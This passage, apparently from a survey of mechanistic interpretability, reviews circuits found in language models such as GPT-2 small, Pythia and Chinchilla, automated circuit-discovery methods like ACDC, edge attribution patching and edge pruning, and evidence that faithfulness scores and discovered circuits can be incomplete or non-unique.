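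Swaps to a smaller digit mostly failed, because the head generally favours later items over earlier ones and the last-digit features do not account for this bias. The features could not steer days or letters. The calculation from the weights shows that the head increments, but the features explain only part of how.

Gould and colleagues also examined the Pythia head on ordinary text. Finding the next item was its most common function and accounted for 38 per cent of its benefit to the model's predictions. The head also helped to complete acronyms, copy earlier tokens and predict items later in a sequence than the immediate successor.

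A successor head needs other components to pick out the token to increment. Lan, Torr and Barez (2023), in *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation*, looked for these components in GPT-2 small with prompts like "Kyle was born in March. Bob was born in April. Madison was born in". They used the same templates for numerals, number words and months, and found a set of components shared across all three.

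1. Head 1.5 links items of the same type, such as months with months. Head 4.4 links them only if they are in order.
2. Head 7.11 carries this information to the final token and attends more to recent items than to earlier ones.
3. Head 9.1, a successor head, attends almost entirely to the last item.
4. MLP 9 then makes the next item the model's top prediction.

Lan and colleagues partly disagree with Gould and colleagues about where the increment happens. In most of their prompts, the right answer becomes the top prediction only after MLP 9, and ablating this layer reduces performance by more than 90 per cent. Ablating head 9.1 reduces it by between 28 and 43 per cent, depending on the list. They conclude that MLP 9 is mainly responsible for the increment and that the head may only strengthen the answer or serve as a backup. The head could also write the next item too weakly to overtake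 the last one, with MLP 9 amplifying it, and ranking the predictions is not enough to distinguish these possibilities. Head 9.1 and MLP 9 also belong to the greater-than circuit, which fits the successor heads' bias towards later items.

Llama-2-7B contains heads with similar attention patterns. Head 5.25 links items that are in order, and head 20.17 attends to the last item and promotes its successor. But the circuits in this model have 80 to 100 components, and most of the MLP layers were necessary.

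Removing the sequence heads from Llama-2-7B also made it fail on at least 92 per cent of two-digit additions and subtractions, compared with 20 to 33 per cent after removing random heads. Lan and colleagues take this as evidence that arithmetic and sequence continuation share circuits. The result shows that arithmetic depends on some of these heads, but not that the model adds by counting upwards, because the heads might contribute something as basic as reading numbers.

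### Acronyms, pronouns and verb agreement

In *How does GPT-2 Predict Acronyms?*, García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024) studied a task whose answer is three tokens long, and explained it one letter at a time. Given "The Chief Executive Officer (", GPT-2 small should continue with C, E and O. To rule out memorised acronyms, they used invented ones such as "The Wreck Vibe Zipper (WVZ)". Their circuit has eight attention heads and no MLPs.

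Four "letter mover" heads (8.11, 9.9, 10.10 and 11.4) attend to the capital letter of the next word and copy it. For the second and third letters, they use the preceding letter to locate that word. Four other heads (1.0, 2.2, 4.11 and 5.8) carry the same information from the previous word through a longer, weaker path.

The first letter has no predecessor in the acronym, so the heads need another cue to position. They seem to get it from how strongly earlier heads attend to the start-of-text marker, since this attention generally weakens further into the text. Swapping the first and third words' attention to the marker, along with their position embeddings, changed the average first prediction from the first letter to the third. Swapping the position embeddings alone had almost no effect.

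With all other heads mean-ablated, the circuit performed as well as the full model or slightly better. The averages came from acronym prompts, though, so they preserved any information that an acronym comes next. The weights also support the copying step, since the combined OV matrices of the letter movers map a capital letter with a space before it to the same letter without the space.

The evidence on pronouns is more limited. Mathwin and colleagues (2023) outlined a circuit in GPT-2 small for completing questions such as "Lina is a great friend, isn't" with "she", and presented it as preliminary.

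In subject-verb agreement, the model has to choose "are" after "The keys on the table" and "is" after "The key on the table". An early study, *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models* (2021), found no consistent role for individual attention heads, and the effects of changing the subject's number summed to nearly zero over all the heads.

Later studies of other models did find one. In Gemma, an open model from Google, *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages* (2024) identified a head that writes the subject's number (singular or plural) along a single direction at the position just before the verb. MLP neurons read this direction. One of them promotes "are" and "were" when its activation is positive, and "is" and "was" when it is negative. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) describes a similar arrangement in Pythia-1B,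 where head 13.7 carries the subject's number and a few neurons promote or suppress particular verb forms.

Neither circuit fully explains how its model determines whether the subject is singular or plural. In Pythia-1B, when averages replaced the information that attention heads at the subject copy from that same position, the preference for the right verb only fell from 3.48 to 3.43, so that part of attention contributes little.

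Other recent studies of agreement do not go as far. *Identifying a Circuit for Verb Conjugation in GPT-2* (2025) sorts heads by what they attend to, but describes this sorting as inconclusive. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026) compares languages by correlating maps of which heads matter. A high correlation would show that two languages rely on heads in the same places, but those heads could still pass different signals, as Franco and colleagues often found in mGPT.

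### The same heads in different tasks

Explaining a model one task at a time would be hopeless if every task had its own circuit. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) tested whether two tasks that look unrelated share circuit components. One was indirect object identification. In the other, the prompt lists three objects on a table, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of the pencil. The researchers used GPT-2 medium because GPT-2 small did poorly on the colour task, and they first found the indirect object identification circuit again in the larger model.

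The coloured-objects circuit starts the same way. Duplicate-token and induction heads detect that "pencil" has occurred before. "Content gatherer" heads then move the words "pencil" and "color" from the question to the final position. Mover heads use this information to attend to one of the three colours and copy it. When the researchers stopped the content gatherers from attending to the question, accuracy fell to 35 per cent, about the same as guessing among the three colours.

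The 2 per cent of heads that mattered most for each task came to 32 heads in total, and 25 of them (78 per cent) served both tasks. Of the other seven, three content gatherers mattered only for the colours, while three inhibition heads and a negative mover mattered only for the names. The exact percentage depends on the cut-off, and Merullo and colleagues acknowledge that overlap is hard to quantify.

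GPT-2 medium got only 49.6 per cent of the colour questions right, although it always chose one of the three colours on the table. The inhibition heads, which steer the mover heads in the Mary-and-John task, were active here too but spread their attention over all the colours, including the right one. When Merullo and colleagues forced the three inhibition heads and the negative mover head to attend to the two wrong colours, accuracy rose to 93.7 per cent with no new errors.

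This intervention is useful as a test of the circuit but not as a repair, because whoever applies it must already know which colours are wrong. Changing only the negative mover raised accuracy to 78.1 per cent, which is unsurprising because that head lowers the logit of whatever it attends to. Changing only the inhibition heads was more informative, because it raised accuracy to 81.5 per cent and also made the movers attend less to the wrong colours, as expected from the Mary-and-John circuit.

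The acronym circuit gives further evidence of reuse. Five of its eight heads (2.2, 4.11, 5.8, 9.9 and 10.10) also belong to the Mary-and-John circuit in GPT-2 small, whereas eight heads chosen at random would share only one or two with it on average. Some of the shared heads also have similar roles. Heads 2.2 and 4.11 attend to the previous token in both tasks, and 9.9 copies a name in the Mary-and-John task and a letter in the acronym task. The greater-than circuit shares only two of its seven heads with the Mary-and-John circuit, which is close to chance. Reuse seems common among tasks that involve copying, but it isn't universal. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) warns against assuming either reuse or its absence in a new setting.

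### Larger models

Most of these circuits come from models with fewer than two billion parameters. Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, applied the same methods to Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepMind. They gave it multiple-choice questions with options labelled A to D and studied how it gets from the right answer to the right letter. Smaller versions of Chinchilla cannot do this. The 7-billion-parameter version scored 32 per cent when the researchers scored it on the texts of the answers, but 26 per cent, about chance, when it had to give the letter.

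The study found that 45 components (32 attention heads and 13 MLP layers) account for 80 per cent of the positive direct contributions to the right letter. Transferring the outputs of all 45 from one question to another recovered most of the model's accuracy. In the main route, "content gatherer" heads, particularly 24.18, attend to the text of the correct answer and bring information about it to the final token. "Correct letter" heads, such as 40.62, then use this information to attend to the matching label and copy it.

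Lieberum and colleagues also found that three dimensions of the correct letter heads' queries and keys were enough to preserve the heads' performance. In this space, the keys for A, B, C and D formed the corners of a tetrahedron, and the queries pointed towards the corner for the right answer. Part of this code appears to represent an item's position in the list ("first item", "second item" and so on), whatever its label. Another part is specific to the letters A, B, C and D, since the same dimensions recovered only a third to a half of the loss when the labels were random letters.

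The methods worked at this size, but the explanation covers only the end of the process. The study did not cover how Chinchilla decides which answer is correct, which is the harder part of the task.

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025), by Prakash and colleagues, examines the reasoning of a Llama model with 70 billion parameters in more depth. The model reads short stories in which two characters each change the state of an object, for example by filling a bottle or a cup, and might not see what the other does. It then has to report what one of them believes.

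According to the paper, the model gives each character, object and state an identifier for its order in the story, and stores the character's and object's identifiers together at the state's token. When asked about a character and an object, the model looks back for the matching pair and retrieves the state's identifier. It then uses that identifier in a second lookback to fetch the word for the state. If the story says that one character can see the other, a further lookback adds the effects of the observed character's actions to the observer's beliefs. This account is more abstract than a list of attention heads, and it is based on simple stories written from a template.

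### Progress since 2022

The table rates each circuit on the four-level scale.

| Behaviour | Model | Main components | Level | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Later year | GPT-2 small | 7 heads, MLPs 8–11 | Described | Why the neurons fire for the right start years |
| Incrementing a token | Pythia-1.4B | Head 12.0, first MLP | Partly derived from the weights | The bias towards later items; days and letters |
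| Next item in a sequence | GPT-2 small | Heads 1.5, 4.4, 7.11, 9.1; MLP 9 | Described | Whether the head or the MLP increments |
| Acronyms | GPT-2 small | 8 heads | Described, copying step read from the weights | How the model knows that an acronym comes next |
| Gendered pronouns | GPT-2 small | Preliminary outline | Located | A confirmed algorithm |
| Verb agreement | Pythia-1B, Gemma | One main head, MLP neurons | Described | How the model determines the subject's number |
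| Coloured objects | GPT-2 medium | Induction, content gatherer and mover heads | Described, partly tested | Why the inhibition heads attend to every colour |
| Multiple-choice letter | Chinchilla 70B | 32 heads, 13 MLPs | Partly described | How the model finds the right answer |
| Characters' beliefs | Llama 70B | Order identifiers in the residual stream | Described | Whether it holds for less regular stories |

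Researchers have tested few of these circuits with anything like the greedy search that found gaps in the Mary-and-John circuit. They usually tested faithfulness, and less often completeness.

Nanda's 2022 list of open problems included eleven specific items about natural language. Researchers have since described circuits for two of them, continuing common sequences and predicting three-letter acronyms, and a preliminary circuit for pronouns. Numbered lists are partly explained. Gould and colleagues showed that successor heads are necessary for them, but not how the model finds the previous number when a long paragraph separates it from the next. Factual recall and counting, also on the list, have received much more research. Turning a person's name into an email address and capitalising the first word of a sentence still seem to lack a published circuit.

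## Automated search for circuits

Researchers found most of the circuits above by hand, patching their way back from the output one component at a time. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, pointed out that many studies followed this routine and wrote a program to carry it out. The researcher still has to choose three things before the search can start:

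- Pairs of prompts, as in activation patching. The clean prompt produces the behaviour, and its corrupted partner differs in the detail that matters.
- A metric. This can be the logit difference, or the KL divergence, which measures how far the circuit's output probabilities are from the full model's and is 0 when they are identical.
- The units of the graph. These are usually attention heads and MLP layers. Neurons and features also work, but they make the graph much larger.

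Every component receives the sum of all earlier outputs, so an edge runs from each component to every later one. In GPT-2 small, an edge can start at any of 157 components (144 heads, 12 MLP layers and the token embeddings), and each head takes separate inputs for its queries, keys and values. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 edges in total.

To cut an edge, the search gives one receiver the sender's output from the corrupted prompt, while other receivers still get the current output. Let m_uv be 1 if the search keeps the edge from u to v and 0 if it cuts it. Let z_u be the sender's output in the current run and z′_u its output on the corrupted prompt. The input to v is then

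Σ_u [m_uv z_u + (1 − m_uv) z′_u].

Keeping every edge is equivalent to running the full model on the clean prompt, and cutting every edge to running it on the corrupted prompt. The aim is to find a setting in between that keeps few edges but preserves the behaviour. There are 2^32,491 settings, which is too many to try.

### Testing edges one at a time

Conmy and colleagues called their algorithm ACDC, for Automatic Circuit DisCovery.

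1. Start with the full graph and choose a threshold τ.
2. Begin at the output and work backwards through the components.
3. At each component, cut one incoming edge and run the model on the prompts.
4. Leave the edge out for good if the KL divergence from the full model rises by less than τ. Otherwise restore it.
5. Repeat until every edge has had its turn.

If G is the full model, H the graph that remains and D the KL divergence, the test in step 4 is

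D(G‖H without the edge) − D(G‖H) < τ.

A higher threshold gives a smaller circuit. ACDC runs each test on a graph that earlier cuts have changed, so the order of testing can affect the result. For example, when two parallel chains feed an OR gate, ACDC can cut whichever it tests first and then has to keep the other.

In the greater-than task, ACDC kept 68 edges, all in the circuit researchers had found by hand. In the Mary-and-John task, it returned nine heads, all among the 26 in the original circuit. That run merged the queries, keys and values of each head into one input and took eight minutes on a data-centre GPU. Searches that kept more than a tenth of the edges sometimes took several hours.

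The nine heads did not include the negative name movers. With logit difference as its metric, ACDC missed them at every threshold, because removing a head that lowers the right answer's logit improves that metric. With KL divergence and a much lower threshold, ACDC found them, but it also kept heads outside the published circuit, such as 9.2 and 11.11.

Conmy and colleagues also measured how well the search separates edges in a published circuit from all the others, using the area under the ROC curve, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. ACDC scored 0.87 on the Mary-and-John task and 0.85 on greater-than when it used KL divergence, but 0.59 and 0.46 when it used each task's own metric.

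The published circuits are an imperfect benchmark, since the people who found them probably included some unnecessary edges and missed some important ones. Two test models avoid this problem because a compiler called Tracr built them from known programs. ACDC recovered both circuits perfectly when it replaced cut edges with zeros, but scored only 0.68 and 0.20 when it used corrupted activations. ACDC can find the right circuit, but only with settings a researcher would not know in advance for a new task.

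### Estimating all the edges at once

ACDC needs a forward pass (one run of the model on the prompts) for every edge. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, avoided this by estimating the effect of each cut from a gradient. Their method, edge attribution patching (EAP), scores the edge from u to v as

score = (z′_u − z_u) · ∂M/∂x_v,

where M is the metric and x_v is the input to v. The first factor is how much the sender's output would change, and the second is how sensitive the metric is to changes at the receiver.

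This example uses invented numbers and two-dimensional vectors. A head's output is (2, 1) on the clean prompt and (0.5, 1.5) on the corrupted one, a change of (−1.5, 0.5). The gradient of the logit difference at a later MLP layer's input is (0.8, −0.4). The score for the edge between them is −1.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × (−0.4) = −1.4, so EAP's estimate is that cutting the edge would lower the logit difference by 1.4. A second head feeds the same MLP layer, and its output changes by (0.5, 1). The score for its edge is 0.5 × 0.8 + 1 × (−0.4) = 0.4 − 0.4 = 0.

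Both edges use the same gradient because they enter the same receiver. Two forward passes produce the clean and corrupted outputs, and one backward pass (the calculation that produces gradients) gives the gradient at every receiver, so three passes are enough to score all 32,491 edges. EAP then keeps the edges with the largest absolute scores, so components that work against the right answer can stay in the circuit.

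Syed and colleagues found that EAP's estimates correlated only weakly with the measured effects of cutting each edge (R² = 0.27) in a small model that completes Python documentation, and were about twice as large as the real effects. EAP nevertheless matched the published circuits better than ACDC on two of three tasks. A search may not need accurate effect sizes, because it only has to rank important edges above unimportant ones. On the Mary-and-John task, only six edges outside the published circuit scored beyond ±0.25. Syed and colleagues recommend using EAP to discard most edges and then running ACDC on the rest, which worked better than EAP alone on the documentation task.

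### When the gradient is flat

EAP fails when the metric is flat near the clean prompt but changes further away. Suppose an edge carries a single number, which is 2 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. The logit difference rises by 3 as this number goes from 0 to 1, then stays level. Cutting the edge would lower the logit difference by 3, but the gradient at 2 is zero, so EAP gives the edge a score of (0 − 2) × 0 = 0 and may discard it.

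Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov fix this by averaging the gradient over several points between the two prompts, a technique known as integrated gradients. Their version, EAP-IG, blends the token embeddings of the clean and corrupted prompts in m different proportions and runs the model on each blend:

score = (z′_u − z_u) · (1/m) Σ_{k=1..m} ∂M/∂x_v, with the gradient taken at the blend z′ + (k/m)(z − z′).

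Here z and z′ without subscripts are the embeddings of the two prompts. With five blends, and assuming the number on the edge changes in proportion to the blend, the gradients at 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2 are 3, 3, 0, 0 and 0, which average 1.2. The score is (0 − 2) × 1.2 = −2.4, close to the true −3, and more blends would bring it closer.

The same change makes KL divergence usable as the metric. On the clean prompt, the uncut model's KL divergence from itself is exactly 0, which is the minimum, so every gradient is zero and plain EAP gives every edge a score of zero.

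On six tasks in GPT-2 small, EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's and often more so, although measuring each edge directly sometimes gave better circuits than either method. The components in both methods' circuits overlapped heavily with those found by direct patching, even where EAP's circuits were less faithful. A circuit can contain nearly all the right heads and still fail because one connection between them is missing. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov conclude that measuring overlap is no substitute for testing faithfulness.

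### Learning which edges to keep

The methods above judge edges one by one, so they can miss edges that only matter in combination. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, adjust all the edges together. They freeze the model's weights and let each m_uv take any value between 0 and 1, so that a receiver gets a mixture of the clean and corrupted outputs. Gradient descent then adjusts the values to minimise

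D(G‖H) + λ₁(t − s) + λ₂(t − s)²,

where s is the share of edges cut and t is a target that rises during training. The first term keeps the circuit's predictions close to the model's, and the others push it to cut more edges. The values of λ₁ and λ₂ adjust during training to enforce the target. At the end, each m_uv becomes 0 or 1.

Training initially stalled with too many edges left, so Bhaskar and colleagues added a second set of switches that can remove all of a component's outgoing edges at once. On Mary-and-John prompts from 30 templates, edge pruning matched the faithfulness of the next-best method with 2.65 times fewer edges. It also recovered both Tracr circuits perfectly.

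The table compares the computation for one batch of prompts in GPT-2 small.

| Method | How it judges edges | Passes through the model |
|---|---|---|
| ACDC | Cuts each one and measures the effect | About 32,500 forward |
| EAP | Change in output times gradient | 2 forward, 1 backward |
| EAP-IG | The same, with the gradient averaged over 5 blends | About 5 times as many as EAP |
| Edge pruning | Learns all the switches together | At least 1 forward and 1 backward per training step |

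Only ACDC's count grows with the number of edges, because ACDC tests each edge once. The number of edges grows roughly with the square of the number of components, not exponentially as Syed and colleagues state. Even so, CodeLlama-13B, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on code, has 3.88 million edges, far too many to test one at a time.

Edge pruning worked on CodeLlama-13B, although it needs extra memory to store every component's output separately. Bhaskar and colleagues searched for the circuit that evaluates expressions made of "true", "false", "and", "or" and "not", once with an instruction in the prompt and once with worked examples instead. Each circuit matched the model's performance with about 0.04 per cent of the model's edges. The smaller circuit shared 62.7 per cent of its edges with the larger one, and each performed well on the other's prompts.

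### Comparing the methods on one task

Researchers who introduce a search method usually choose their own tasks and ways of scoring. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which Mueller, Geiger and colleagues published in 2025, ranks methods on a fixed set of tasks that includes indirect object identification and arithmetic. A common standard is useful because changing the type of ablation can reverse a ranking.

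Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, present CircuitKIT, a software library with 13 search algorithms. They ran six of them on the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small. The six include three methods not described above:

- EAP-GP resembles EAP-IG, but instead of blending the prompts in a straight line, it chooses each step according to how the model responds.
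- IBCircuit, from Bian, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *IBCircuit*, learns which components it can replace with random noise while preserving the model's predictions. It therefore needs no corrupted prompts.
- CD-T splits every activation into a relevant and an irrelevant part and follows both through the model, without using gradients.

The first two score columns show how much of the model's performance the circuit kept, where 1 is all of it. In one test, the rest of the model received corrupted activations, and in the other it received zeros. The next column shows how many of 15 heads from the original circuit were among the algorithm's 15 highest-scoring components.

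| Algorithm | Rest corrupted | Rest set to zero | Known heads in top 15 | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 1.00 | 0.88 | 9 | 66 |
| EAP-IG | 1.00 | 0.70 | 9 | 87 |
| EAP-GP | 1.00 | 0.22 | 10 | 140 |
| ACDC | 0.21 | 0.04 | 2 | 3,322 |
| IBCircuit | 0.49 | 0.71 | 5 | 63 |
| CD-T | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0 | 25 |

A random choice of 15 components would include only one or two of the known heads, so the three gradient methods clearly found part of the published circuit. ACDC's result looks much worse than in 2023, when it found nine correct heads. Seth and colleagues attribute this to the set-up, which converted ACDC's variable-length list of edges into a fixed number of components. Running time is a fairer comparison, and ACDC took about 50 times as long as EAP.

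CD-T's zero is weaker evidence against the method than it appears, because 12 of its top 15 components were MLP layers and the answer key contains only attention heads. CD-T may therefore have detected part of the MLPs' role, which the original account leaves unexplained, but its scores don't show what those layers do.

The perfect scores in the first column are also less impressive than they seem. In another CircuitKIT experiment, the same size setting produced a large circuit, containing 70 per cent of a Llama model's components. On the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small, a random set of components the same size as EAP-IG's circuit scored nearly half as well. The comparison uses only one run of each algorithm, so small differences between the methods may not mean much.

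### From a list of edges to an explanation

All these methods return a list of edges or components, sometimes with a score for each, which counts as "located" on the four-level scale. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) notes that automated methods do not yet assign interpretations to nodes. We can call ACDC's nine heads "name movers" or "S-inhibition heads" only because Wang and colleagues had already studied what they attend to and what they write. For a new task, someone has to do that work after the search ends, perhaps with a language model's help, and there may be many edges to interpret. CodeLlama's 0.04 per cent still amounts to about 1,500 edges.

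You cannot tell from the list of edges that a search returns whether they form one mechanism or several. Most searches average each edge's score over all the prompts, and Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) found in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* that a search run on a mixture of two unrelated tasks can return a single circuit that is faithful to both.

A search can also merge two roles into one node. In the Python documentation model, researchers working by hand had found that head 1.4 does different jobs at two token positions. ACDC also found the head, but its graph had one node per head across all positions, so its output could not show that the head had two jobs.

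## Why a circuit can pass the tests and still be incomplete or one of many

A circuit can reproduce a model's answers without being the mechanism the model normally uses. Components in the model compensate when others are ablated, and several routes may lead to the same answer. The test score also depends on the prompts, the measure and what replaces the ablated components.

### Self-repair

The backup name movers in GPT-2 small are one case of a more general phenomenon. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied it in a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family, using prompts that ask for a fact, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". They measured each layer's importance by its direct effect and its total effect. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's top answer. The total effect is how far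 that logit falls when they ablate the layer and let the change affect later layers.

For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. We would expect it to be at least as large, since later layers also lose an input they may need. The two measures correlated poorly except in the late layers.

McGrath and colleagues ablated one attention layer at a time, replacing its output with its outputs on 15 other prompts, and then measured every layer's direct effect again. In their examples, one later attention layer contributed more while the other attention layers hardly changed. When they ablated layer 18, for instance, layer 20 made up for part of the lost effect. Many later MLP layers normally lower the top answer's logit, and they lowered it less once the ablated layer was no longer raising it.

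Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that an attention layer adds 3 to the right answer's logit. If we ablate this layer, a later attention layer adds 1 more than before and the MLPs subtract 1 less. The logit falls by only 1, so the ablated layer looks only a third as important as its direct effect suggests.

The repair is usually partial, since ablation still lowered the answer's logit on average. The MLPs contribute to it much as the negative heads do in the Mary-and-John task. It is less clear whether the layer that compensates only restores the answer or also supplies other information the ablated layer would have passed on.

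Self-repair can hide a component from a search that uses noising, just as one branch of an OR gate can hide the other. It can also inflate a faithfulness score. Ablating everything outside the circuit may activate components inside it that do little in the intact model, and their extra contribution then counts toward the score.

### How the test changes the score

Wang and colleagues reported that their circuit kept 87 per cent of GPT-2 small's logit difference. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, repeated the test with small changes to the method, and some versions gave scores above 100 per cent or below 0.

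- Cutting individual edges instead of whole heads raised the score substantially.
- Replacing activations with those from a single three-name prompt, instead of an average over many, lowered it.
- Ignoring the token positions at which the circuit says each head is active lowered it too.
- Averaging over a larger set of three-name prompts raised it.

Wang and colleagues had described their circuit as a set of edges at particular token positions but tested it by ablating whole heads. The version of the test that best matches their description gave a median well above 100 per cent.

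The result even depends on the order of the arithmetic. Suppose the model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 1. Averaging the logit differences before dividing gives 2 ÷ 2.25, or 89 per cent. Calculating a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gives (75 + 200) ÷ 2, or 137.5 per cent. Wang and colleagues averaged first, which also gives the lower figure on the real prompts.

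The scores also varied widely between prompts. The middle half of the scores could span 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of per cent, presumably because the model's own logit difference was close to zero on those prompts. The average can therefore be good even if the circuit overshoots on some prompts and falls short on others. Miller and colleagues recommend reporting the worst cases as well.

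Their study also explains why ACDC recovered the circuits of the two compiled Tracr models when it replaced activations with zeros but not when it used corrupted activations. In the model that calculates what share of the characters so far are "x", one edge carries only each token's position, which is the same on every prompt. Corrupted activations preserve that information, so cutting the edge has no effect and ACDC rightly drops it. Zeros destroy the information, so ACDC has to keep the edge.

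The reference circuits assumed that ablated activations were set to zero. When Miller and colleagues scored the search against reference circuits defined for corrupted activations, ACDC and two other methods recovered both circuits perfectly. The choice of ablation is therefore part of the definition of the task. In the Mary-and-John task, a circuit defined by zero ablation has to include the decision to produce a name at all. Mean ablation leaves that decision in place, so the circuit only has to determine which name to produce.

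### Published circuits under statistical tests

Faithfulness scores have no obvious pass mark, so it is unclear whether 87 per cent is enough. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) replaced such scores with three strict statistical tests.

- Equivalence: on a random prompt, the circuit and the model should each have about an even chance of scoring higher than the other. The researchers allowed anything between 40 and 60 per cent.
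- Independence: after the removal of the circuit, the rest of the model's scores should have no statistical relation to the full model's scores.
- Minimality: removing any edge should matter more than removing an irrelevant one. To get irrelevant edges for comparison, they added random paths to the circuit and removed an edge from those.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
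| Two compiled models | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction, small model | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Python documentation, small model | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object identification, GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than, GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |

Some of these failures are weak evidence against a circuit. A circuit that always scores 0.01 below the model would fail the equivalence test, because it never outscores the model. Passing is not conclusive either. A circuit passes the equivalence and independence tests when they detect no difference, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their tests miss a real one.

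Shi and colleagues found that two circuits were not minimal. They could remove about half the edges of the greater-than circuit, and about a fifth of those in the indirect object circuit, with little effect on faithfulness. Every head in the indirect object circuit had passed Wang and colleagues' original minimality test. The two results are compatible because Wang and colleagues could first remove other heads to expose the contribution of a backup head, while Shi and colleagues tested each edge with the rest of the circuit in place. Some of the edges that look unnecessary may lead to backup heads.

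The published circuits did well on an easier test, which compares a circuit with random subgraphs. The two GPT-2 circuits were significantly more faithful than random subgraphs 90 per cent the size of the whole model. Removing any of the four circuits from trained models also did more damage than removing the same number of random edges from outside it.

In the removal test, however, replacing either GPT-2 circuit's activations with corrupted ones did more damage than replacing the entire model's. Zero ablation did not produce this effect, so Shi and colleagues warn against judging a circuit only by the damage its removal causes.

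### Two circuits with almost no edges in common

All these tests examine a circuit that someone has already proposed. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) asked whether the same model contains another circuit that would pass equally well. They credit Méloux and colleagues (2025) with asking whether explanations are unique for simple models and tasks, and they extended the question to GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M.

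Their search builds on DiscoGP, a method that learns which edges to keep, much as edge pruning does. DiscoGP sets all the other edges to zero, so the subgraph has to work without any background activity. Their search adds a penalty for reusing edges.

1. Give every edge e an adjustable number l_e. The function σ converts it to a value between 0 and 1 that expresses how strongly the search favours keeping the edge. Adding random noise and applying a cut-off of 0.5 yields a definite set of edges.
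2. Adjust these numbers by gradient descent. The loss rewards a subgraph that gives the right answer, has few edges and leaves the rest of the model unable to do the task. Call the resulting set of edges R.
3. Start a new search with an extra term in the loss,

L_overlap = (1/|E|) Σ_{e∈R} σ(l_e),

where |E| is the number of edges in the model. An edge from R now costs more than an edge outside it.
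4. Repeat to find further subgraphs.

The complete loss is

L = L_fidelity + λ_s L_sparsity + λ_c L_complete + λ_o L_overlap,

and the λ values set the weight of each aim. The search can still use an edge from R if no cheaper alternative works.

On the Mary-and-John task, this produced two subgraphs, of 1,158 and 1,289 edges. Each ranked the right name above the wrong one on every prompt. They shared 96 of their 2,351 distinct edges, or 4.1 per cent. Eight other benchmarks, mostly on grammatical agreement, gave overlaps between 5 and 11 per cent. Chen and colleagues conclude that several mechanisms for a task coexist in the model and are active in normal operation, and that a search finds one of them.

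The two subgraphs differ more in their wiring than in their components. One uses 68 per cent of the model's components and the other 73 per cent, so neither is a short list of heads with known roles. The two sets of components overlap by 64 per cent.

The overlap is low, but it is still twice the roughly 46 edges that two random sets of these sizes would share, even though the penalty discouraged reuse. Without the penalty, two searches from different random starting points overlapped by 18.5 per cent, more than ten times the chance level. Across 20 searches with the penalty, 11 edges appeared every time, when none would be expected to by chance. This suggests that the model does rely on some edges more than others for this task, though far fewer than a search returns.

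### Does the intact model use both?

Chen and colleagues ran each subgraph alone, with everything else set to zero. Success shows that these edges can do the task under those conditions. But a search with more than 32,000 switches might build a working solution from parts that the intact model uses differently, much as training builds one from weights.

Their removal test is evidence against there being two independent mechanisms. Removing the first subgraph leaves 93 per cent of the second in place, yet accuracy falls to 46.2 per cent, slightly below guessing. If the second subgraph could do the task alone in the model, we would expect it to keep working. The evidence is not decisive, because removing the first subgraph also changes the inputs to the second, and because the search is designed to find edges whose loss disables the model.

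An even smaller subgraph is a clearer example of a solution the model probably doesn't use. The 11 recurring edges alone scored over 90 per cent, and a further search reduced them to three that scored 86.7 per cent. These run from the input tokens to the first MLP layer, from there to the values of head 10.7, and from that head to the output.

Head 10.7 is the copy-suppression head, which in the intact model attends mainly to "Mary" and lowers its logit. In the three-edge subgraph, its queries and keys receive no input, so it should attend equally to every earlier token. "John" occurs twice and "Mary" once, so the head lowers the logit of "John" more, which leaves "Mary" with the higher logit. This explanation is an inference from the three edges and the head's known behaviour. If it is right, the subgraph solves the task by suppressing the name that occurs more often, using a head that normally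 suppresses the correct answer.

Chen and colleagues use this subgraph to argue that no edge is indispensable. Removing any one of the three from the full model left accuracy at 99.8 per cent or higher, but removing any two reduced it to about 31 per cent, so the edges matter greatly as a group. These results need an independent check, because cutting the last edge already stops head 10.7 from writing directly to the output, and it's hard to see why also cutting one of its inputs should lower accuracy by another 68 points.

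When the researchers barred all three edges, the search found no subgraph that scored above 80 per cent on the full task. It did succeed on prompts with a single word order, which Chen and colleagues take as evidence that even this core is avoidable. But a single word order makes the task much easier, because the right answer is always the first name or always the second, so a subgraph can succeed without detecting which name repeats.

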